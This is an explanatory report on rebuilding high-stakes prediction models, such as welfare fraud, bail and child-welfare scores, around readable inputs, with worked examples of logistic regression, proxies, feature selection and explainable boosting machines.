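# Rebuilding high-stakes prediction models around inputs that people can understand and check

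## Why some prediction models are rebuilt so that their inputs can be checked

A risk prediction model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as that a borrower will default or that a benefit claimant was overpaid. Banks use these estimates to price or refuse loans, welfare agencies use them to choose which files to inspect, and courts in the United States consult them on bail and parole. Some of these models are so complex, or so closely guarded, that the people they affect cannot tell how a given fact changes the estimate. Researchers have responded by designing models that let a person see the inputs, follow how each one affects the estimate, and correct any that are wrong. Some public bodies have rebuilt their own models in similar ways.

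### From a record to a decision

An agency that pays housing benefit might use a prediction model to find overpayments. The model receives items from the agency's record on each claimant, such as the number of job changes in the past year, and each item is called a *feature*. For claimants whose files inspectors have already checked, the agency also knows whether there was an overpayment, and this recorded outcome is called the *label*. Training means searching for a formula that recovers the labels of past cases from their features as well as possible. The agency then uses the formula to score people whose outcome it does not know, and an inspector opens only the files that score above a chosen threshold.

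The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that a score need not come from data. The body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a two-feature model with a threshold, and any patient can redo the calculation. The index also tends to overstate the risk of tall people, and its readability does not correct that error.

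Labels need as much scrutiny as features, since a developer can train only on what somebody wrote down. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared what eight deployed systems were meant to predict with the recorded outcome that stood in for it. Four of the eight look like this:

| System | Meant to predict | Label | Decision about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
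| COMPAS | Risk before trial | New arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate the family |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | A place in a programme for high-risk patients |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment, or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

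Healthcare costs are a poor measure of medical need, partly because people with worse access to care have smaller bills. Making a model's inputs perfectly readable would not fix this problem.

### One formula, worked through

Logistic regression adds weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the housing agency ends up with this formula (the weights are invented):

log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × late income declarations − 0.02 × months at current address + 0.5 × job changes

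The odds of an overpayment are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The agency converts the log-odds back to a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

A claimant has made two late declarations in the past year, has lived at the same address for 25 months and has changed jobs once. The log-odds are −3 + 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1.4, a probability of about 0.20. With one more late declaration and nothing else changed, the log-odds rise to −0.6 and the probability to about 0.35.

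An extra late declaration multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or roughly 2.2, for every claimant. Even in a model this simple, though, its effect on the probability depends on the claimant's starting probability. A claimant at log-odds of −3 goes from about 5% to 10%, a much smaller increase than the 15 points above.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A *false positive* is a case that the model flags although nothing is wrong, which here means that an inspector opens a correct file needlessly. The opposite mistake is a missed overpayment. The course text *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* describes 0.5 as a common default, but that threshold minimises the total harm only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If the agency thinks a missed overpayment is three times as bad as a needless inspection, it should open every file for which 3p exceeds 1 − p, which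 means a probability p above one quarter. The third late declaration raises our claimant's probability from below one quarter to above it. If a clerk entered that declaration by mistake, the inspection still happens, but a claimant who can see the formula and the record can find the cause in a few minutes.

To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The health software company Epic advertised an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured 0.63, which means the tool ranked the two patients in the wrong order in roughly 37 of 100 such pairs. An AUC can also be inflated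 by the choice of test cases. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a fertility medicine model for which this happened because the sample contained many obvious cases.

### Black boxes and the alternatives

The housing agency could replace its formula with a neural network, a model that passes the inputs through many layers of learned weights. It could also keep the formula and refuse to show it to anyone. Researchers would call either one a *black-box model*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines the term as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary.

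An *interpretable model* is one whose own structure shows how each input affects the result. Rudin and colleagues describe it as a model that the developer restricts, in ways that suit the field, so that people can follow it more easily. For example, the developer might allow only a handful of inputs, or require that more late declarations never lower the score. The three-input formula above meets both restrictions.

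A *post-hoc explanation* keeps the black-box model and uses a separate method to describe its output afterwards. A lender might run a rejected application again with different figures and tell the applicant that $1,000 less debt would have changed the decision. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto, makes much the same distinction, using "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it produced a particular decision.

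### What a redesign may aim at

People want different things from a model they can check. Sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine learning. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) extended that scheme. Dividing what people want into four aims is useful for redesigning a model.

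The most basic check is to see which inputs a model uses, and even this can matter a good deal. COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that American courts use for bail and parole, does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account; judges are supposed to add that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know the charge is left out, which they could have learned from a plain list of inputs.

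Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that determine whether a person can understand how each input affects a model's result: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. A linear effect changes the result by the same amount for each equal step in the input. A monotonic effect can vary in size but never changes direction. A continuous effect has no sudden jumps, so a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the result. Dimensionality is the number of inputs, which matters because people lose track of how variables act together when there are many of them.

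The housing agency can also change an input's effect. If it decides that job changes should not count against anyone, it can set that weight to zero and work out how every score changes, though it would probably want to retrain the other weights as well. Finally, a claimant, a journalist or a court can check a score by repeating the calculation, without asking the agency's permission.

Outsiders cannot check COMPAS because its formula is secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model if it were not a trade secret. The company that owns it can presumably read and alter the formula, but a defendant can do neither. A published neural network is hard to check because it is too complex. Anyone can download it, list its inputs and run it, but an extra job change may raise one claimant's score and lower another's, depending on everything else in the record,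 and no reader can keep track of all those interactions.

Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a 2017 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, plays down this second failure, pointing out that with a known algorithm, however complex, one can always ask what the result would have been had the person been a year older or earned $1,000 more. That may be enough for the person concerned, but it helps much less with a policy that covers everyone. A commenter under the post objected that if a model behaves erratically, knowing the result for $500, $1,000 and $1,500 of extra income doesn't show what it would be for $501.

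Apart from the commercial value of secrecy, the usual argument against openness is that people will game a score they understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any better at repaying. Rudin answers that a score open to gaming was badly designed, and that people should have to become better credit risks to raise their scores. Selbst and Barocas think that no general answer exists. Whether gaming is a problem seems to depend on the individual input. A claimant who wants fewer late declarations on file has to declare on time, which is what the agency wants, whereas a borrower can get a higher credit limit without changing their behaviour.

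People could still object to a model that met all four aims. Felten imagines a lender that considers the colour of applicants' socks and has sound statistics to support doing so. Everyone can see the input and what it does, but many would still call the decision unreasonable.

### High stakes and repeated errors

In this report, a high-stakes decision is one in which a single mistake can seriously harm someone, through lost income, detention or the wrong treatment. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed around problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where mistakes do little harm, but that even one false positive may be too many when the stakes are high. Not every model needs to be readable. Rudin and colleagues exempt advertising, for example, and tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers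 of the heart on a scan.

A prediction can be wrong because of errors in the input data or in the formula. The recidivism model COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, some of which staff type in by hand. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries were wrong, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one error. If errors are independent, the figure is 73% for 130 entries and about 5% for five. Because these errors are random, two people in identical circumstances may get different decisions.

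A caseworker who wrongly distrusts people who change jobs harms only the claimants he or she handles, but a formula with a weight that encodes the same mistake applies it to every file the agency holds. Suppose an agency scores 500,000 files a year and the faulty weight pushes 1% of them over the threshold for inspection. The agency will carry out 5,000 needless inspections, all of people who changed jobs, and the next year's run will pick out the same kind of people again. A badly chosen threshold can also cause errors across many cases. Wang and colleagues report that some American jurisdictions use a pre-trial tool trained on data from places with more than ten times their own rate of violent reoffending, and that the tool's risk thresholds therefore lead them to detain too many people. They also report that a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against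 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data that the parents had no way to contest.

### Where the present debate comes from

Prediction models that people can check are much older than the term "interpretable machine learning". The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) begins with the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up a points system for parole in Illinois that people could read without a computer. According to Rudin, it gave a prisoner points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin and colleagues trace interpretable machine learning itself to the expert systems of the 1950s, which applied rules written by hand.

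The term became popular much later, around 2015 according to Molnar and colleagues, who base the date on web searches and the number of papers. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests a few years earlier. A much-cited example from medicine also appeared in 2015, a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The term "explainable AI", or XAI, came into use in about 2016. Molnar and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms, while Rudin and colleagues insist that explaining a black box is different from building a readable model.

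The push for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions goes back to Rudin's 2018 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2019 and shaped the current debate. Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The paper also suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the strict rule, if applied too broadly, could deter companies from useful work, and that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build.

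Lipton had warned two years earlier that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning and covers several different properties, so a claim that a model is interpretable should specify the sense. *Simulatability* means that a person can work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. This is true of the three-input formula but not of a logistic regression with 500 inputs, even though the two have the same form. *Decomposability* means that every input, weight and step has a plain meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution, which is not possible for deep neural networks. Post-hoc explanations differ from all three properties because they may convey something useful without showing how the model works. On this view, no family of models is inherently interpretable, and a compact neural network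 can be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

The field still has not agreed on what makes a model interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) found no accepted definition and held that what counts as understandable depends on the audience. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts its models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. Rudin and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a single measure of interpretability to suit every problem, since nobody expects that of predictive performance. That is a fair reply for a hospital choosing a model for its own wards, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to compare two vendors' claims.

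Decomposability is the property most relevant to checking inputs, and Lipton attaches two cautions to it. Each input must mean something to the reader, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed features. The meaning of a weight also depends on which other inputs the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether other inputs identify people who are old, very young or immunodeficient.

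## Choosing and engineering inputs that people can understand

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions, so most people can follow one without training. MIT's lecture notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* include a tree for predicting Californian house prices that hardly anyone could use, because the developer ran a principal component analysis before training it. This analysis replaces the original columns of data with new ones, each a weighted mixture of the old. A typical question in such a tree is whether component 2 exceeds some value. The answer depends on income, location and number of rooms together, so a homeowner who thinks the estimate is wrong has no single fact to look up.

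*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in child welfare, where mistakes do far more harm. The researchers worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county. These staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and spend five to ten minutes on each. The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model, but it has 461 inputs. Three teams of screeners tried the score on old cases, and all three had reservations.

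The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool whose main page has a bar for each input, showing how far it raised or lowered the score. They tested it on 12 data and social scientists and then on 13 screeners, giving each person seven case descriptions with synthetic input data. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and rated the bars helpful in 91.8% of them. They rated a page for changing inputs and seeing how the score changed helpful in 16.4%. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the synthetic data had no true outcomes to compare against.

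Much of the confusion came from the inputs, even though people had chosen each one by hand and described it in ordinary English. The model had the child's age in years and also a yes/no input for each age band, so the bars could make it look as if being under one mattered a lot while age did not matter. Screeners were confused by "child has siblings: false". One saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The researchers fixed these problems by changing the display, not the model. They merged the age bars into one, reworded the false statements ("child does not have siblings") and showed only ten inputs by default.

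### From a record to a feature

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) collects such problems from child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, cardiac surgery and satellite monitoring. Most of them arose in the process of turning raw records into the numbers that the models received.

A developer first selects which parts of the record to give the model. The housing agency might pick the date of the last move, the type of tenancy and the log of income declarations. A regression can't use a raw log, so the developer aggregates it, for instance into "late declarations in the past year: 2". The claimant can compare that number with other people's, but can no longer see which declarations were late or by how many days. Developers can also have a language model draft features from free text.

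How much aggregation helps depends on the reader. Six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted the patient's actual pulse signal, because an average hid the anomalies they look for. Security analysts likewise preferred the raw network logs. But people who study online courses wanted a single "participation" feature in place of separate counts of forum posts and hours of video.

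Many models accept only numbers, so developers replace a category with a set of yes/no columns, which is called one-hot encoding. Tenancy type becomes "tenancy is private: false", "tenancy is council: true" and so on. Someone who changes these columns one at a time can create a tenancy that is both private and council. Column names also tend to be hard to understand. LA DCFS's *Appendix A. Risk Stratified Model Features* (2022), the input list for a child-welfare model in Los Angeles County, includes a column called "focus_allegvictim_age_0_current_any" with the description "Age at current referral – infant". Using that description as the column's name would easily and fully fix the problem.

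Grouping replaces a number with the range it falls in. Zytek and colleagues use a forest dataset in which a site at 3,179 metres falls in the range from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, set only by making all the ranges equally wide. An ecologist would call the site subalpine. Ranges can also be confusing when they overlap. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents a method for building small points-based models, includes a model for Dutch defendants with one input for "10 or fewer, or more than 20" previous cases and another for "20 or fewer". A defendant with five cases meets both conditions and gets −3 and −5 points. Rewriting the inputs as three separate ranges leaves every total unchanged and puts this defendant's −8 on a single line.

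Records also have gaps, and many models cannot run with a value missing, so developers usually fill in a plausible one, such as the average. Charts that mixed real readings with filled ones confused satellite operators, who asked for the filled ones to be marked. A benefit claimant has more reason to want that mark, because a filled value is a claim about them that nobody recorded.

### One input in both directions

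Scaling is the easiest step to undo, and it can change what a reader thinks an input does. In the housing formula, the constant was −3 and each month at the current address had a weight of −0.02.

Suppose claimants have spent 60 months at their address on average, with a standard deviation of 40. To standardise the input, the developer subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the claimant with 25 months gets (25 − 60) / 40 = −0.875. The weight becomes −0.02 × 40 = −0.8, and the constant drops from −3 to −4.2 to make up for the subtracted average. The claimant's time at the address now adds −0.8 × −0.875 = 0.7 to the log-odds. The late declarations and job change still add 1.6 and 0.5, so the total is −4.2 + 0.7 + 1.6 + 0.5 = −1.4, as before.

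Converting back to months takes two lines of arithmetic: −0.875 × 40 + 60 = 25 months, and −0.8 / 40 = −0.02 per month. But the input's contribution has a different sign in each formula. Living at the address for 25 months lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in the original formula and raises them by 0.7 in the standardised one. Both are correct, because the first contribution is relative to somebody who moved in today and the second is relative to the average claimant.

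Sibyl's bars also use an average as their baseline. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) reports that three past abuse referrals can lower a child's score, because children in the database may have had far more on average. A screener who doesn't know about the baseline could reasonably conclude that the model is broken.

The agency might prefer bands of under one year, one to five years, and over five years. The claimant falls in the middle band, which is easy to understand, but nobody can recover the original 25 months from it. People with 13 and 59 months get identical treatment, and a claimant's score jumps on the first anniversary of moving in. An agency that uses bands should therefore keep the original value on file.

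*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of reversal for explanations. In its housing example, the software turns a median income of 1.23 back into $34,231 and merges the yes/no columns for distance from the sea into one value, "near bay". It also replaces the latitude and longitude with the neighbourhood name, San Bruno. The last change is a translation rather than a reversal, because the model still uses the coordinates and can treat two blocks in San Bruno differently.

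### What different people need from an input

The 2022 paper by Zytek and colleagues sorts the properties of a feature by who needs them. Model builders care about the form the model works on. Decision makers and the people affected by their decisions mostly want to reason about the world.

| Property | What it requires | Example | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Model builders |
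| Model-compatible | The model can run on it | "Colour is blue: true" | Model builders |
| Model-ready | Has the final form used in training | Normalised horsepower | Model builders |
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | "Age", but not "x12" | Decision makers, affected people |
| Human-worded | Follows the reader's own phrasing | "Has no siblings" | Decision makers, affected people |
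| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that people can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity | Decision makers, affected people |
| Meaningful | The reader has grounds to expect a link with the outcome | Not a missing date of birth | Everyone |
| Abstract concept | Combines several inputs into a familiar idea | "Participation" in a course | Everyone |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the signal | Everyone |
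| Simulatable | The reader could recompute the value | Not "test grade over time", which has no stated formula | Everyone |

(Lipton applied "simulatable" to whole models; here it describes one input.)

Some of the conflicts are only about format, and a builder can resolve them by training on the normalised value and displaying the plain one. Rewording cannot resolve the conflict when an input is predictive but not meaningful to people. The missing birth dates made no sense to screeners, but they presumably helped the Colorado model, perhaps because parents with incomplete records tend to have had little contact with the agency. Zytek and colleagues warn that a builder who uses only inputs that people already find meaningful gives up the chance to discover real patterns that nobody expected.

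Features that represent abstract concepts are quick to read but hard to check. For example, a developer could include race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors", and someone reading the finished model would see only a reasonable label and weight. An agency that uses such a feature should publish its formula, which also makes the feature simulatable.

The taxonomy is based on one team's experience, and there is little outside evidence to compare it with. The team reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that 30 offered any definition. Only one measured interpretability with users, by having 35 online workers calculate a feature's value from its formula. The team also worked mostly with decision makers, so its claims about the people affected by the decisions are largely inference. A parent under investigation may well want more traceability than a screener who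 has ten minutes per case.

### What the child-welfare retraining showed

While working with the screeners, the researchers retrained the child-welfare model using only inputs that met their definitions of interpretability. Zytek called the loss of performance "almost negligible" in an MIT news article, *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022). The article gives no figure, and neither the Sibyl paper nor the taxonomy paper reports the experiment, so these sources don't show how many of the 461 inputs the team kept, which measure of performance it used or how far performance fell.

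A small loss of accuracy is plausible. Many of the 461 inputs had weights at or near zero, and the age bands largely repeated the child's age, so removing them would have changed few scores. But the missing birth dates did visibly change a score, and dropping inputs of that kind could reduce accuracy more. The result is promising, but it is only one case and can't establish that models with readable inputs are usually almost as accurate.

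In the MIT notes' house-price example, a model using automatically engineered features and one using the dataset's original columns both reached an R² of about 0.85, meaning that each accounted for about 85% of the variation in prices. But Zytek (2025) notes in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* that readable features sometimes improve a model and sometimes reduce its performance significantly. An agency may also be unable to retrain its model because of regulation or a lack of money.

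### Testing an input before admitting it

Before training a model, an agency can ask what each candidate input means, whether it is available when the decision is made, how reliably it is recorded, why it should be linked to the outcome, and whether the person affected by the decision can contest it. When France rebuilt the score that selects benefit files for checks, it wrote its own rule for which inputs to allow.

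An input needs a clear definition as well as clear wording. "Yearly miles travelled" could be a total, an average or a trend. A claimant should be able to state what the input measures and over what period.

It is easy to include an input that won't be available when the model is used, because the training data contain each file's whole history. Suppose the housing agency includes "inspector's note on file". Inspectors write notes mostly when they find an overpayment, so the input predicts overpayments very well in old files, but it is always blank in new ones. The model then does very well in testing and fails in use. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare score in Pennsylvania, guarded against this. According to Allegheny County (2024), they analysed nearly 77,000 referrals using 800 features that had been available when staff screened each referral.

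To judge whether an input is reliable, the agency needs to know who enters the value and which people have the fullest records. Even an accurate entry can reflect how closely the authorities were watching someone. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the Allegheny tool, objects to the tool's use of data from the criminal justice and behavioural health systems because of long-standing disparities in whom those systems target.

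Before training, it is best to write down why an input should be linked to the outcome and in which direction. For example, a late income declaration delays the adjustment of a benefit, so late declarations should be linked to more overpayments. After training, it is too easy to invent an explanation for whatever sign the weight has. A written reason doesn't prove causation, but it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

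People can contest an input by correcting a false entry or changing a true one. For example, a claimant can show that a declaration recorded as late arrived on time. If it was late, it drops out of a twelve-month count of late declarations after a year. An input such as "ever referred to child welfare" can be corrected if it is wrong, but a true entry is permanent. The ACLU audit argues that such features leave families no way to escape their pasts.

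The Allegheny tool may still have done more good than harm. A study by Rittenhouse, accepted for publication in May 2026, used the tool's introduction to measure its effect and found that it reduced disparities between Black and White children in screening decisions and removals from home. However, a tool that narrows the gap between groups can still leave an individual family with no recourse.

### Why dropping a sensitive input leaves proxies

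Some inputs pass every one of those tests and still carry information about a characteristic that the agency left out on purpose. Such an input is called a *proxy*. Suppose the housing agency has 1,000 claimants and wants to treat them alike whatever their country of birth:

| | District A | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Born in the country | 80 | 720 | 800 |

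Past files show overpayments for 20% of claimants born abroad and 10% of other claimants, perhaps because inspectors used to check people born abroad more closely. Within each group, the rate is the same in both districts, so the district is unrelated to overpayments once birthplace is taken into account.

A model that uses country of birth predicts a 20% chance of overpayment for claimants born abroad and 10% for the rest. If the agency inspects everyone above 15%, it inspects all 200 claimants born abroad and nobody else. The agency then deletes country of birth but keeps district as an input. District A has 160 claimants born abroad and 80 born in the country, so 160 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.1 = 40 of its 240 claimants were overpaid, or 16.7%. Elsewhere the figure is 80 of 760, or 10.5%. The agency now inspects everyone in District A, which includes 80% of claimants born abroad and 10% of the rest.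 Deleting country of birth reduces the gap in inspection rates only from 100 percentage points to 70, and 80 people born in the country now face inspection because they live in a district where most claimants were born abroad.

The inputs leave out country of birth but include district, which acts as a proxy for it. To detect the proxy, the agency can try to predict country of birth from the remaining inputs. Guessing "born abroad" for everyone in District A and "not born abroad" for everyone else is right for 880 of the 1,000 claimants, compared with 800 for guessing "not born abroad" every time. This check requires the agency to hold the sensitive data, even though the model never uses it.

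Deleting the district as well would give everyone the same score of 12%. The agency could instead train with both inputs and then assign every claimant the same average value for country of birth when scoring. The trained model would give the district no weight, so everyone would again score 12%. However, the law may not let an agency train on country of birth. Real proxies usually also have some predictive value of their own. For example, a district with many short tenancies might produce more overpayments for that reason, and the agency would then have to decide how much of that effect to use.

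### Choosing fewer inputs

A model with five inputs has ten pairs to examine for overlaps like the one between age and age bands, while a model with 461 inputs has 106,030. Every extra input is also one more entry that somebody can get wrong. Sibyl shows only the ten largest bars by default, which makes the page easier to read, but the other inputs still count towards the score. A model that uses only ten inputs is therefore easier to check than one that only displays ten.

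Backward selection starts with all the candidate inputs. The developer removes each one in turn, retrains the model, and measures performance on files held back from training. The developer then permanently drops the input whose removal lowers performance least, and repeats the process. The agency might start with twelve inputs and an AUC of 0.74, get down to five with 0.73, and stop there because removing any of the five would lower the AUC by another 0.02. Going from 461 inputs to ten this way means training more than 106,000 models, so as a shortcut developers often standardise the inputs and drop the one with the smallest weight after each fit. They also need another set of files for the final test, because repeatedly choosing inputs using the earlier set will have made the model's performance on it look better than it really is.

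A sparsity penalty makes the choice during training. The LASSO, the method behind the Colorado model, looks for the weights w that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where λ sets the price of a weight. An input stays in only if it reduces the error by more than its weight costs. In the simplest case, a linear regression on standardised and uncorrelated inputs with half the mean squared error as the measure of error, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05 become 0.70, 0.20 and 0. A penalty on squared weights would shrink all three and eliminate none. The surviving weights are too small, so developers sometimes retrain on the chosen inputs without the penalty.

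Measuring time at an address in months rather than years gives it a much smaller weight, and therefore a smaller penalty, for the same effect. To avoid this, developers standardise the inputs first, and they should convert the weights back to the original units before showing them to anybody.

Using fewer inputs can make predictions worse, and researchers have measured this effect in Swiss data. Neither method takes into account whether a person can understand the remaining inputs. If two inputs nearly duplicate each other, removing one barely affects the predictions, and a small change in the data can decide which one is removed. An agency that leaves this choice to the software may end up with the more obscure input. The agency does better to apply the admission tests first, then choose by hand between near-duplicates, favouring the one a claimant could check, and only then let the procedure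 cut the list.

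## Model forms that show what each input does

The housing agency's formula adds 0.8 to the log-odds for every late income declaration, so the sixth counts as much as the first. But perhaps one late declaration means little, two are a warning sign, and any more add almost nothing. An additive model can express that pattern because it replaces each input's single weight with a curve. A scoring system instead simplifies the weights to a few whole-number points, so that a nurse or a claimant can total the score on paper.

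### Additive models

An additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, coded as 1 for an overpayment and 0 for none, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of an overpayment. The link function g converts that probability to the scale on which the model adds its terms, which is the log-odds for a yes/no outcome. The constant b₀ is the same for everyone. Each fᵢ is a *shape function*, a curve that gives the contribution of input xᵢ at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ gives an extra contribution for a combination of two inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

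Suppose the agency trains an additive model on the three inputs of its old formula and one new one, the number of months since an inspector last checked the file. Software usually cuts each input into ranges and learns one number per range, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains. Each curve is then a staircase that fits in one row of a table (the numbers are invented):

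| Input | Contribution to the log-odds | This claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Late declarations in the past year | 0: −0.7; 1: +0.3; 2: +0.9; 3 or more: +1.1 | 2, so +0.9 |
| Months at current address | 0–6: +0.5; 7–24: +0.2; 25–60: −0.1; over 60: −0.3 | 25, so −0.1 |
| Job changes in the past year | 0: −0.2; 1: +0.3; 2 or more: +0.6 | 1, so +0.3 |
| Months since the last check | 0–12: −0.3; 13–36: 0; over 36: +0.4 | 40, so +0.4 |

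The constant is −2.0, a probability of 12%. The claimant's log-odds are −2.0 + 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.5, a probability of about 38%. This is above the agency's 25% threshold, so an inspector opens the file. A third late declaration would add only 0.2 to the log-odds and bring the probability to 43%.

The four rows are the whole model. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes that graphs of the curves describe exactly how an additive model computes its prediction, whereas SHAP and LIME only estimate contributions. Pair terms make the model harder to read. The agency might find that late declarations matter less for people who have just changed jobs, and add a term of −0.2 for claimants with two late declarations and one job change. Our claimant's probability would fall to 0.33, but the effect of a job change would now depend on the number of late declarations. Developers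 usually draw a pair term as a heat map, a grid with one input along each side and a colour for each contribution. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* acknowledges that heat maps are harder to understand than curves.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees. Microsoft researchers developed it, and the city of Amsterdam later trained one to select welfare applications for investigation. The InterpretML documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* outlines the training procedure.

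The software first divides each numerical input into ranges. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tried from 64 to 512 ranges per input, far more than in the table above.

The model begins with the constant alone. If 12% of past files contained an overpayment, every claimant starts at log-odds of −2.0. The software then grows a small tree that splits only on the number of late declarations. Suppose the tree separates claimants with two or more late declarations from everyone else, and 30% of the files in this group contained an overpayment. The prediction of 12% is too low for the group by 0.18. To convert this gap into a step on the log-odds scale, the software divides it by p(1 − p), where p is the current prediction. This gives 0.18 / (0.12 × 0.88), or about 1.7. The full step would overshoot, since moving from 12% to 30% takes only 1.15, but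 the software multiplies the step by a small learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the curve for late declarations rises by 0.017 for this group.

The next tree may use only months at the address, and the software fits it to the errors that remain. Later trees use job changes, months since the last check, and then late declarations again, for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The software rotates through the inputs because they overlap. People who change jobs may also tend to declare their income late, and if the software finished one curve before starting the other, the first curve would include both effects. Because the software takes tiny steps and rotates, the order of the inputs makes no real difference.

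Training stops when further trees no longer improve predictions on files that the developer held back. All the trees for late declarations add up to one curve, so the software can store that curve as a lookup table and discard the trees. The software also repeats the procedure on different random subsamples of the files and averages the results, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one subsample. Where the curves from different subsamples disagree, there is probably too little data to support the averaged curve.

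The software then uses an algorithm called FAST to rank all possible pairs of inputs, because training a full term for every pair would take far too long with hundreds of inputs. The model gets terms for only the best pairs, ten by default according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble, 2023).

Because EBM training cycles through every input, even a useless input ends up with a curve. Greenwell and colleagues trained an EBM on 369 inputs to predict how fast the nerve disease ALS progresses, and the model had 379 terms. Few doctors would review that many graphs. The researchers then treated each term's output as a new input and fitted a LASSO to them. They allowed only weights of zero or more, because a negative weight would turn a curve upside down. The LASSO kept 19 terms, and the prediction error hardly changed. However, the researchers used the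 same test patients to choose the penalty size and to measure the error, so the smaller model might lose more accuracy on new patients.

### Forcing an effect to run in one direction

A *monotonic constraint* prevents a curve from changing direction. It can ensure, for example, that more late declarations never lower a claimant's score. Suppose the agency's training files cover 900 claimants with two late declarations and only 100 with three or more, and by chance the smaller group had few overpayments. Without the constraint, the curve would drop from +0.9 at two to perhaps +0.7 at three, and a claimant could lower their score by missing another deadline.

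One remedy is to replace both steps with their weighted average, (900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.88. Another is to reject, during training, any tree that would make the curve fall. A logistic regression or a scoring system has one weight per input, so forbidding a negative weight is enough.

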